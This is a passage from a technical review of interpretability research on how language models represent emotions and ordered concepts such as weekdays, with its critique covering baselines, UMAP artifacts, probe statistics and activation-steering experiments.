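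Another of their experiments gives better evidence that broad categories of emotion matter. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotions without naming the emotion, and the largest Llama model had to identify it. The model chose the exact word 15.2% of the time and a word from the correct category, out of six, 87.1% of the time. About 85% of its wrong answers were therefore in the correct category. Valence alone can't explain this, because a random word of the correct valence would be in the correct category less than half the time.

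### Which descriptions are compatible?

Emotions can form families and also vary along valence and arousal axes, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude's emotion space as having both. The families also depend on other dimensions. For example, valence and arousal barely separate anger from fear, yet these are two of the families that Gemma shares most clearly with Claude. The participation ratios for the six Gemma models, between 6.9 and 8.4, also suggest that more than two directions are important. Families are compatible with a hierarchy too, since a family can contain smaller groups of near-synonyms.

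The circle and the V may not conflict, because the lists of emotions differ so much. Differences between models seem to matter less, at least within one family. When Hollowell aligned the PC1–PC2 maps of the Gemma models in nine pairs, none needed a rotation of more than 2.2°, and the remaining mismatch was small.

The case for curvature is weak. Choi and Weber themselves call the emotion spaces "almost Euclidean", and Isomap's advantage disappears once the map has two dimensions. A ring or a V could still lie in a flat plane, where two linear axes would describe every point on the shape.

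The two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension gives a further hint. Hollowell put it at about 4.3 for the Gemma models, well below the participation ratios. Either a curved surface or near-synonyms could produce this gap. If an emotion word has one very close synonym, its nearest neighbour is much closer than its second nearest, which lowers the estimate. Hollowell did not calculate the estimate's uncertainty.

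## Is the structure in the words or built by the network?

Stories about grief contain words such as "funeral" and "tears", so a program that only counted words could tell them from stories about joy. Emotion vectors might therefore show a valence axis and sensible families even if the network only looked up words. To see how much of the geometry depends on more than this lookup, Hollowell repeated the analysis of Gemma-2-27B without running any of its 46 layers.

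### The geometry before the first layer

A token's static embedding is its fixed vector before the first layer. Hollowell looked up these vectors for the same 205,200 stories, averaged them from the 50th token on, and computed emotion vectors as before. The neutral components came from the static embeddings of the neutral dialogues. This baseline ignores word order, so "she was calm, not afraid" and "she was afraid, not calm" give the same average.

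Much of the geometry found at layer 31 was already there. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The ten k-means families matched those at layer 31 with an adjusted Rand index of 0.48, about as well as the two least similar k-means runs at layer 31 match each other (0.47). PC1 correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Arousal was the exception: PC2 correlated with it at 0.18, compared with 0.67 at layer 31.

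A bag of words also produces near-synonyms and intuitive families, so they are poor evidence that a network understands emotional situations. But it only partly explains the valence axis. Valence ratings account for about 23% of the variation in PC1 at the baseline and 52% at layer 31, based on squared correlations.

The baseline doesn't show that all of this structure is in Gemma's embeddings, however. Each baseline vector is

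v(e) = Σ (p(w, e) − p̄(w)) · E(w)

where E(w) is the embedding of token w, p(w, e) is the token's share of the text in stories about emotion e, and p̄(w) is its average share over all the emotions. If the embeddings were random vectors of equal length, they would be nearly perpendicular, and the similarity between two emotions would depend almost entirely on how often their stories use the same words. "Afraid" and "scared" would still come out close together, because Claude wrote similar stories for them. Some of the baseline geometry may therefore come from Claude's choice of words. Repeating the calculation with a random vector for each token would show how much, but Hollowell does not report this control.

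### Is arousal missing from the words?

Hollowell concludes that "the network has to build arousal for itself", but the evidence supports the narrower claim that PC2 of the baseline is not arousal. The layer 26 results showed that PC2 alone can predict arousal poorly when arousal is spread over two components, and Hollowell does not report whether other components of the baseline predict it.

Research on older word vectors suggests that the structure might already be in the words. *Skip-gram*, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector that helps to predict the words around it. *The principals of meaning* (Hollis and Westbury, 2016) found that skip-gram vectors organise meaning mainly by affective distinctions. According to Hollowell's summary, valence appears among the leading components but arousal does not. Yet Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud (2017), in *Extrapolating human judgments from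 skip-gram vector representations of word meaning*, used such vectors to estimate human ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness for 78,286 words. So word vectors can contain information about arousal even if it is not one of their leading components.

Valence is easier to find. *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* classifies a word as positive if its vector is closer to the vector for "positive" than to the one for "negative". This method needs no training on human ratings and no network that processes sentences.

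### Where the geometry changes

Hollowell then measured the geometry at all 46 layers, numbered 0 to 45. Each layer has a matrix of cosine similarities between the 171 emotion vectors, and the second column below gives the cosine similarity between that matrix and the one for layer 31. The third column gives how many of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours are the same as at layer 31. Up to layer 26, the arousal figures are absolute values of the correlation, whose sign changes from layer to layer.

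| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Neighbours in common | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | 0.882 | not reported | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

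The measurements in the table hardly change over the first 22 layers. Most of the change comes in layers 22 to 26, and the arrangement stays almost the same from layer 27 to layer 34. The correlation with valence also makes nearly all of its gain in layers 22 to 26. The network therefore improves the correlations with both valence and arousal, but the correlation with valence starts much higher.

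A second measure changes at the same depth. Hollowell treated each emotion vector as if it came from the last layer and ranked all 256,000 tokens by how strongly the vector favoured them. The median rank of the emotion's own word improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. Word frequency explained only 2–7% of the variation in the layer at which emotions became readable. But vectors for any concept might become readable at this depth, and Hollowell has not yet tested other concepts.

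Claude's profile looks smoother than Gemma's. Sofroniew and colleagues compared 14 evenly spaced layers from the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a fairly stable arrangement from the early-middle layers on. Judging only from the published plot, Hollowell sees a gradual approach to one plateau, whereas Gemma has an early regime and a late one. If the difference is real, coarse sampling probably didn't cause it, because widely spaced samples would make a jump look more abrupt. Not every open model has a jump, either. Hollowell notes that van der Ben and colleagues found one halfway through Apertus-8B but no sharp transition in Gemma-4-E4B.

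### Similar patterns, different directions

Two layers can have a similarity of 0.999 even if "joy" points in a different direction in each. Suppose that at one layer joy, fear and calm have the coordinates (1, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and at a later layer (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The similarities among the three emotions are the same at both layers, so the two tables of similarities match perfectly. But the two vectors for joy are perpendicular, so a probe for joy from the first layer would detect nothing at the second.

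Sofroniew and colleagues found almost exactly this situation within Claude. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned to each, and computed one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two vectors for any given emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions was very similar in both sets. Claude therefore has at least two copies of the same arrangement in different directions.

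Neighbouring layers probably share more than that, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the earlier contents in place. How much they share in Gemma is unknown. Hollowell tried to find the depth at which each emotion vector stops changing direction, but for 61% of emotions the direction changed least between adjacent layers in the last few layers, where changes related to the model's output dominate the measurement. Researchers who want to use a vector from layer 31 at another layer should check it there first.

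### What later layers add

The static baseline can't represent anything that depends on how words combine. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for such effects in Claude with pairs of nearly identical prompts.

One pair of prompts again varies a dose of Tylenol, this time to follow the effect through the layers. In both, a user who feels great and is no longer in pain asks for help getting more. The user has taken 1,000 mg in one prompt and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no systematic difference in the "terrified" vector's activation. In later layers the activation was higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap was largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both prompts, so the user's mood doesn't explain the difference. The vector seems to respond to the danger of the situation, or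 to the worried reply that is likely to follow.

Another pair begins by saying that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then continues with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed mainly at the changed word, but in late layers the difference continued through the shared sentence.

Negation takes several layers to have its full effect. In early layers, an emotion's vector was about equally active at the emotion word whether the user reported feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. By the late layers, its activation in the negated version had fallen almost to zero. "Not" comes before the emotion word, so the information was available from the start, but early layers had not yet combined the two.

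The last test used 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At a word that refers to one of them, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was barely active in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Since "her" has no emotional content of its own, the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text. This is strong evidence against a simple word-based account.

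These tests show that Claude's later layers compute something that isn't in the words alone. They don't show how much of the geometry depends on that computation, because the static baseline was tested on Gemma and the paired prompts on Claude. Nobody has reported both tests on the same model.

The two sets of results are compatible even if they hold for every model. Each centroid averages 1,200 stories, and most stories about fear contain many fearful words. A layer that responds to individual words could therefore place "afraid" next to "scared", and so could one that responds to whole situations. The arrangement of the centroids can stay much the same between the two layers while the vectors' response to a particular sentence changes completely.

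### The search for a lasting emotional state

In all these tests, the vectors responded to whatever was relevant at that point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation that stays active throughout a character's turns, even when the emotion is irrelevant to the words.

They generated dialogues that each start with a description of a character's emotional state, then trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character was given, using activations from that character's turns. They tested it on the 10% of the data they had held back, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

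| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these figures, the classifier failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and activations were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-back dialogues would share those quirks, so high accuracy on them is not very reassuring. The drop to 39% on neutral topics is also a warning sign, because a lasting state should be readable whatever the character talks about.

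One failed search with a linear classifier isn't strong evidence against a lasting state, which could have a non-linear form. The model might also work without one, because its attention mechanism stores information about every earlier token and can look up a character's emotion when it becomes relevant, as seems to happen with "her".

The emotion vectors are better described as tracking the emotion concept relevant to the current or next phrase. In eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, activations at the colon after "Assistant" had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. High activation of the "afraid" vector at one token is therefore weak evidence about what a character feels a paragraph later. The vectors also aren't specific to a particular character, since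 replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave very similar vectors.

### Regular text, regular shapes

Why would static embeddings contain a geometry at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, let P(i, j) be the probability of finding them together within a short stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) their individual probabilities. Training simple word vectors amounts roughly to choosing them so that the dot product of vectors i and j is close to

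log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

If "January" and "February" occur together three times as often as they would by chance, the target for the dot product of their vectors is log 3, or about 1.1. Two words that tend to occur with the same words have similar targets with every other word, so they get similar vectors.

If the target for two months depends only on how many months apart they are, the table of targets has waves as its eigenvectors, by the same argument that produced the horseshoe. The slowest waves are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year and have equal variance, so together they trace a circle. Years have a first and a last member, so they form an open curve with ripples. If similarity decays at the rate Diaconis and colleagues assumed, Karkada and colleagues' formulas give the same frequencies as the horseshoe. Training has already done something close to PCA on the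 text, so an arch or a ripple may be present in the vectors themselves and not just in a researcher's plot.

The predicted shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B. In a harder test, Karkada and colleagues removed the information about which months occur together by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is also a verb). Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and how often a month occurs with them is enough to place it on the circle. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on people listing the months in sequence.

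Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained small networks to compress lists of the words in a passage and then reconstruct them. When the networks had to compress the lists heavily, words that occur together got vectors pointing in similar directions, because "December" in a passage then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". This produced clusters of related words and a circle of months. With less compression the clusters weakened, but they returned when training penalised large weights, as language-model training commonly does.

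Co-occurrence can't explain every regular shape, though. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to name the compass direction from one US city to another, with no pair of cities appearing more than once. The task rewarded knowing where the cities are, and the network learned a map of them. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

A theory of fixed word vectors also doesn't cover the effects of context. In an example Karkada and colleagues give from Gemma 2 2B, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

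Neither paper tests emotions. Karkada and colleagues studied months, years and US states, while Prieto and colleagues studied months, weekdays, Roman numerals and clusters of words by topic. The explanation could extend to valence, since words such as "funeral" and "party" tend to appear in text of one valence or the other, much as "ski" appears in text about winter. But the predicted shape would be hard to test because, as noted earlier, emotions have no known spacing, unlike months. The removal test doesn't require a known spacing. If the valence axis still appeared in word vectors after the co-occurrence of every pair of emotion words had been set to chance level, the rest of the vocabulary would be enough to produce it.

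## How do activations move as a story unfolds?

A centroid averages over many stories, so it can't show how activations change within one. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked activations in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as it read short stories one sentence at a time, and described the results as paths across a low-dimensional map of emotions. They show fairly convincingly that the model's activations predict how it rates a story's mood. Their evidence for the map, and especially for any curvature in it, is much weaker.

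### From a sentence to a score

The stories come from SimpleStories, a collection of short machine-written stories. Bigelow and colleagues used 2,500 of them for fitting and another 500 for testing. After each sentence, they gave the model the story so far and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy the story was. They asked the same about sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, each in a separate prompt. The score for emotion c after sentence t is

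y(t, c) = (1/10) × [0 · p(0) + 1 · p(1) + … + 10 · p(10)]

where p(i) is the probability that the model gives to the answer i. If it gives 10% to 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average answer is 7.2 and the score is 0.72.

Bigelow and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each sentence, in separate runs where the input was only the story. These activations can't reflect a question about emotion, because the input didn't include one.

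In one 11-sentence story, a boy called Samuel finds an old lantern, whose light reveals a hole in the ground. In the third sentence he falls in, and in the seventh he finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave. He clears away the rocks, and in the last sentence the creatures run out and thank him. The happiness score drops when Samuel falls, the sadness score rises when he finds the creatures, and both changes reverse by the end. Each sentence has six scores, so the story becomes 11 points in six dimensions. On a two-dimensional map, the points form a path from the pleasant side to the unpleasant side and back.

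The path on the activation map connects points from 11 different tokens. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) says that the model "recomputes from full context at every position", so nothing moves along this path inside the model. Consecutive points share all the earlier text, so we should expect a fairly smooth path for almost any property of a story.

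Bigelow and colleagues found that the activation path also reflects how far the story has progressed, so a story whose mood never changed would still trace a path. Subtracting the average activation for each sentence number would remove much of this drift.

### What counts as a belief

The theory behind the paper combines two older ideas. Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 2000 that concepts are regions of a "conceptual space", whose dimensions are attributes such as weight or temperature and where nearby points are similar. Other researchers treat a model's reading as Bayesian inference, in which each new sentence is evidence that changes the probabilities of different interpretations. Bigelow and colleagues define a conceptual belief space, in which each point is a probability distribution over positions in a conceptual space. "Probably sad, but possibly hopeful" is then a single point, and a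 story is a path through such points. For a conceptual space with attributes A₁ to Aₙ, they write the belief space as

B = P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)

where P(A₁) is the set of all probability distributions over the first attribute.

This formula gives each attribute its own distribution, so it can't represent links between them. For example, a reader might expect a story to end either in excited joy or in quiet gloom. The formula can represent uncertainty about valence and about arousal, but not the expectation that joy would come with excitement.

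The scores capture even less, because each one is an average. A sadness score of 0.5 could mean that the model puts most of its probability on ratings near 5, or that it splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10. The 11 probabilities would distinguish these cases, but their average does not.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty separately in a simpler task. They gave a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, a list of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and compared its predictions with the true distribution. After 1,000 numbers, the distribution's average jumped from 300 to 700. The average of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A score like the one for stories would have shown only the change in the average.

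Stories don't allow the same comparison, since there is no correct answer to how sad Samuel's story should seem after seven sentences. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the updating is hard to model directly because the strength of the evidence varies so much between texts. They therefore interpret the paths as Bayesian inference but don't test whether the scores change as Bayes' rule requires.

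### A map drawn from extreme sentences

To find the outer edges of the space, Bigelow and colleagues took the 1,000 sentences that scored highest for each emotion, with at most three from any one story. They made the maps by fitting UMAP and PCA to these sentences, using the six scores for one map and the activations for the other, and then projected other sentences onto the maps. On the score map, happiness is at one end and the negative emotions are at the other, with surprise connecting them.

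This selection can create edges and gaps that the full set of sentences doesn't have. Suppose the sentences filled a disc evenly, with emotionally flat ones in the middle, and a researcher kept only the outermost ones in each of six directions. The map would show six patches around an empty centre. The cut-off is also based on rank rather than a fixed score, so if few of the stories are disgusting, many of the 1,000 "most disgusted" sentences may be only mildly disgusted.

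On a PCA map, the flat sentences, when added later, would land in the empty centre and expose the problem. UMAP may hide it, because it places a new point according to its nearest neighbours among the fitted points. *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP*, a page in the umap-learn documentation, gives an example with handwritten digits. It fits a map to every digit except 2, then adds the 2s, and many land on top of other digits. Ordinary sentences could likewise appear to lie on a shape that only the extreme ones form.

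New points can also drift outwards. Islam and Fleischer (2026), in *On Out-of-sample Embedding in UMAP*, explain that each time UMAP pulls a new point towards a neighbour, by default it also pushes the point away from five randomly chosen points. In the middle of a group these pushes roughly cancel, but near the boundary most of them come from the same side. In a group of handwritten 1s, 104 new points ended up at or beyond the edge, compared with 49 when all the points were mapped together. A sentence at the edge of the emotion map is therefore not necessarily extreme. Refitting the map to a random sample of sentences would show how much of its outline comes from how the sentences were selected.

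### How well do the maps agree?

Bigelow and colleagues placed each emotion at the average map position of its top sentences and measured the distances between these centres. They did the same for two comparison sets of six concepts, one of genres and one a deliberately arbitrary mix that includes animals and magic. The table gives the error of linear probes that predict the scores from activations. It also shows how strongly distances on the score map correlate with distances on the activation map, and how strongly closeness on the score map correlates with the side effects of steering.

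| Concepts | Probe error | Agreement between maps | Closeness and steering side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Genres | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Arbitrary set | 0.11 | 0.71 | Closeness not predictive |

Distances on the emotion score map also had a correlation of 0.93 with distances in Russell and Mehrabian's human ratings of valence and arousal.

These correlations are based on only 15 distances between six emotions, and the distances aren't independent. There are 720 ways to assign six names to six points, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/720, or about 0.0014. Bigelow and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, which must come from a test that ignores the dependence. For the arbitrary set, even that test should give a p-value of about 0.003 with 15 distances. Perhaps the calculation counted each distance twice, or included the zero distance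 from each concept to itself. Including the zeros would usually raise the correlation as well.

The match with human ratings is also weak evidence about arousal. People rated happiness and surprise as pleasant and the other four emotions as unpleasant, so valence dominates the distances between emotions. If I use only the valence ratings, the distances still correlate at about 0.87 with the full human distances.

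 A map that contained no information about arousal could therefore match the human one almost as well as this map does.

The score map and the activation map also agree partly because both use the same top sentences to define each emotion's centre. If many sentences rank in the top 1,000 for both sadness and fear, those two centres will be close together on both maps, whatever the activations represent. Bigelow and colleagues don't report how much the top-1,000 lists overlap. Repeating the analysis with random vectors in place of the activations would show how much agreement the overlap produces.

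The arbitrary set is a rough baseline for concepts that don't form a meaningful family. Its 0.71 is lower than the 0.92 for emotions, as the theory predicts. But with 15 distances in each set, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the distances were independent. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the 0.71 to associations within the stories, where talking animals, for example, often come with magic. Such associations could also explain part of the emotion result.

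### Do the probes support a curved map?

The probes at layer 9 of 32 predict the emotion scores with a typical error of 0.09, or 0.9 points on the ten-point scale. With that error, the probes explain 91% of the variance if the scores' standard deviation is 0.3, but only 44% if it is 0.12. The plots for individual stories suggest that the predictions follow the scores well. This is good evidence that the model registers a story's mood, even though it had not been asked about emotion when it produced the activations. But the probes did almost as well on the arbitrary set, so the result is not evidence of a special space for emotions.

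Linear probes can be accurate whether activations are arranged along a straight or a curved line. In the number task, Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations for different averages lie along a clearly curved line, yet linear classifiers identified the average with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. A better test of curvature is to apply a probe trained on one part of the range to another part. A classifier that separated averages of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the line, as expected if the line bends.

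The same test would work for stories. A researcher could train a happiness probe on gloomy sentences and see whether it still ranks cheerful ones correctly. They could also compare the UMAP distances with straight-line distances between the original activations. If the straight-line distances matched the scores and human ratings equally well, the curved map would be only a convenient picture. Goodfire describes emotions as lying "along a curved structure", but neither test appears in the paper.

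### Steering one emotion moves its neighbours

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the scores would change too. Adding a probe's direction at a single layer had no lasting effect because later layers cancelled the change, so they added it across a span of layers. Adding the difference between two groups' average activations worked at a single layer. This had smaller side effects, but also a smaller maximum effect on the intended emotion.

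Steering towards sadness raised the scores for anger and lowered those for happiness. In general, the closer two emotions were on the score map, the more steering towards one raised the other's score, with a correlation of 0.65. When Bigelow and colleagues split the emotions into two groups, happiness and surprise against the other four, the unintended effect on the opposite group disappeared.

The figure of 0.65 may be too high. For genres, the reported correlation of 0.42 and p-value of 0.01 are consistent with 36 pairs, which is the number you get if you pair each of the six genres with itself as well as with the others. The six self-pairs have zero distance and large effects, so including them produces a correlation even if closeness makes no difference to side effects. That correlation would be 0.40 if distances between different concepts averaged twice their standard deviation and the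 intended effect was two standard deviations above the average side effect. Including the self-pairs could therefore explain the whole result for genres, though probably not all of the result for emotions.

Side effects of this kind can also be explained without a map. If v is the steering vector for sadness and w is the probe for anger, adding α · v to an activation changes the probe's reading by α (w · v). Sad stories are often angry too, so the two directions probably point partly the same way, and steering towards one emotion would raise the probe readings for both. Showing that the map adds information would require its distances to predict the side effects better than the dot products do.

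The arbitrary set is a more useful comparison for steering than it was for the distances. Steering had weaker intended effects and stronger side effects on that set, and closeness on the map didn't predict which concepts would move. This supports the view that emotions form a more coherent family than a random list, though the family's shape remains uncertain.

### The story's mood and the model's

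Every prompt asked about the story, so the scores are judgements about a text. A person can call a story sad without feeling sad, and the paper doesn't claim that Llama feels anything as it reads. The scores also apply to the whole story rather than to a particular character. When Samuel finds the creatures, they are frightened and he may not be, but the model gives only one fear score.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors from third-person stories are more similar to its vectors for the current speaker in a dialogue than to those for the other speaker. So the directions that represent a fictional character's sadness overlap with those active when the assistant speaks. But the current-speaker vectors aren't specific to the assistant, so the overlap suggests a reusable concept of sadness rather than a private state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise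 concludes that the best current evidence is for emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

To learn whether a sad story changes the model's own state in any functional sense, researchers would have to measure something other than its assessment of the story. For example, they could give the model an unrelated task after the story and check whether its choices differ from those it makes after a cheerful story of the same length.

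## Does moving along the fitted shape change behaviour smoothly?

To test whether a model uses a fitted curve, researchers move an activation along the curve while the model runs and check whether the output passes through sensible intermediate values. For weekdays, the output passes through the days in order, but the parts of the curve between days seem to have little meaning in the model. For emotions, no experiment has yet shown that moving an activation along a curve works better than moving it in a straight line.

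### Two routes from Tuesday to Friday

Suppose a researcher wants to change a model's answer from Tuesday to Friday. Let h₀ and h₁ be the centroids for the two days, and let t run from 0 to 1. Linear steering follows the straight line

π(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

Wurgaft and colleagues compare this with manifold steering, which follows the fitted curve:

π(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Here s, the spline through the centroids, maps a position along the curve to a point in activation space, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days. A third of the way from Tuesday to Friday, the straight line reaches a blend of two-thirds Tuesday and one-third Friday, while the curve reaches Wednesday's centroid.

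For every pair of days, they took 50 points along each route in Llama 3.1 8B, substituted each point for the model's own activation at layer 28, and recorded the probabilities of the seven days. They averaged the results over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next in calendar order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single day.

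To put a number on this, they measured how far the steered outputs strayed from the curve they had fitted through the model's natural answers. For two distributions p and q, the distance is

d(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

which is zero if the distributions are identical. They added up the distance to the nearest natural answer along the whole route. The first two columns of figures below give the totals, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last two columns come from a second experiment, described below.

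| Task | Straying, curved route | Straying, straight route | Optimised path's match with the curve (R²) | Straight line's match with the curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved route strays less than half as far as the straight one in every task. But it passes through the centroids of all the days in between, so the output will name those days in order as long as substituting a day's centroid works at all. A stricter test would compare the curved route with a chain of straight segments from each centroid to the next. On an ideal ring of seven days, such a chain is never further from the circle than about 10% of the radius. The existing comparison therefore shows that visiting the days in order is better than cutting across the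 ring, but it hardly tests whether the route between two neighbouring days should curve.

The score doesn't measure smoothness either. If the output stayed at Wednesday for most of a stretch and then switched abruptly to Thursday, nearly every point along it would give a natural answer, and the score would be very good.

### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural answers, then used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce each answer on that path. The optimiser could search 32 of the 64 PCA dimensions in which they had fitted the activation curve. If only the outputs mattered, it could have found any path that produced the right probabilities.

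In all four tasks, the optimised paths came closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. This is better evidence than the forward experiment, because the optimiser was not given the curve's location. The search adjusted 32 numbers to match only eight probabilities, so many other solutions probably existed.

Two details weaken this evidence. When a problem has many solutions, the one an optimiser finds depends partly on where it starts. The R² also counts only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so an optimised path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score. Even by this measure, the R² for age was only 0.47.

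### When the values in between exist

Weekdays are an awkward test case because nobody knows what a model should answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Other concepts, such as a car's position on a slope, have real intermediate values, so it is easy to see which outputs are right. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a simulated car in a valley, then steered the network between two positions on the slope. Steering along the fitted curve produced images of the car moving steadily uphill, while steering along the straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination.

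Sarfati and colleagues found something similar in their number task, where a language model predicts the next draw from a bell-shaped distribution. They took last-layer activations from lists with an average of 300 and tried to move the prediction to an average of 500, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The straight method adds half the difference between two centroids:

x + ½ (x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀)

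By the time the steered predictions averaged 500, they were much too spread out. Steering along a spline through the centroids instead kept their spread close to correct. The spline presumably passes through or near the centroid for 500, so leaving that centroid out of the fit would have been a stricter test.

The widening isn't an inevitable result of using a straight line. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and computes each token's score as a weighted sum of its coordinates. Apart from the rescaling, a halfway activation therefore gives the average of the two sets of log-probabilities. For perfect bell curves centred on 300 and 700, that average is

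−½ [(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] / (2 · 100²) = −(n − 500)² / (2 · 100²) − 2

Making the probabilities add up to 1 removes the −2 and leaves a bell curve centred on 500 with exactly the right width, so the straight method would have worked perfectly. It must have failed because the model's real predictions aren't perfect bell curves (their tails may level off, for instance) or because of the rescaling.

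Still, this experiment has an advantage over the one with weekdays, because anyone can write a list of numbers with an average of 500 and compare the model's natural prediction with the steered one. Sarfati and colleagues also found that they could estimate the probe for an average of 350 from the probes for neighbouring averages without retraining, as we would expect if the representation includes the values in between. However, a second steering method, built from the probes, kept the right width only for averages between about 300 and 500.

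### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the stretches between weekdays mean anything. They fitted the same kind of curve, but to activations from ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then steered at the word for the day in layer 2, leaving almost the whole network to process the change. To keep the rest of each sentence's activation a, they added only the difference between the target point and the centroid c of the day in the sentence:

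x = a + s(u) − c

Moving around the ring at a steady speed changed the output in steps. The output barely changed near each day's point on the ring and changed quickly between those points.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to a tiny change at layer 2. The Jacobian lists the response of each layer 28 coordinate to each layer 2 coordinate, and the square root of the sum of its squared entries gives the overall sensitivity. Sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, and these extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so Gupta and colleagues take the minima as a sign that only the seven days are natural states.

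The size of this effect depends greatly on the direction of change. Sensitivity to movement along the ring was 3.7 times as high between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The ratios for overall sensitivity were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The steps along the ring are therefore well supported in Llama and Mistral, but the spokes are faint in Llama and absent from GPT-2 XL's overall sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a natural activation.

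They also looked for something that might fill the gaps between days. Time of day is the obvious candidate, since Monday evening is closer to Tuesday than Monday morning is. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day slightly towards its neighbour. If the ring represented continuous time, the hours of each day would span about 51° on average, and late evening would lie roughly 25° from the day's centre. In sentences such as "It was 9pm on Monday", the clock time moved the day by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the day by a similar amount.

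The model represents clock time almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Given a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", it predicts an hour. Steering halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Steering in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by between one and two hours. Both interventions were the same size, which makes this comparison the strongest evidence in the paper against reading the ring as a clock.

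When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than to a point between the two days. For an even split between two days, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite statement, but no further from the nearest spoke. The spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to tell cleanly whether the activation lies along one spoke or between the two. Points inside the ring therefore aren't necessarily unnatural, although a straight line between two distant days mostly passes through the gaps between spokes.

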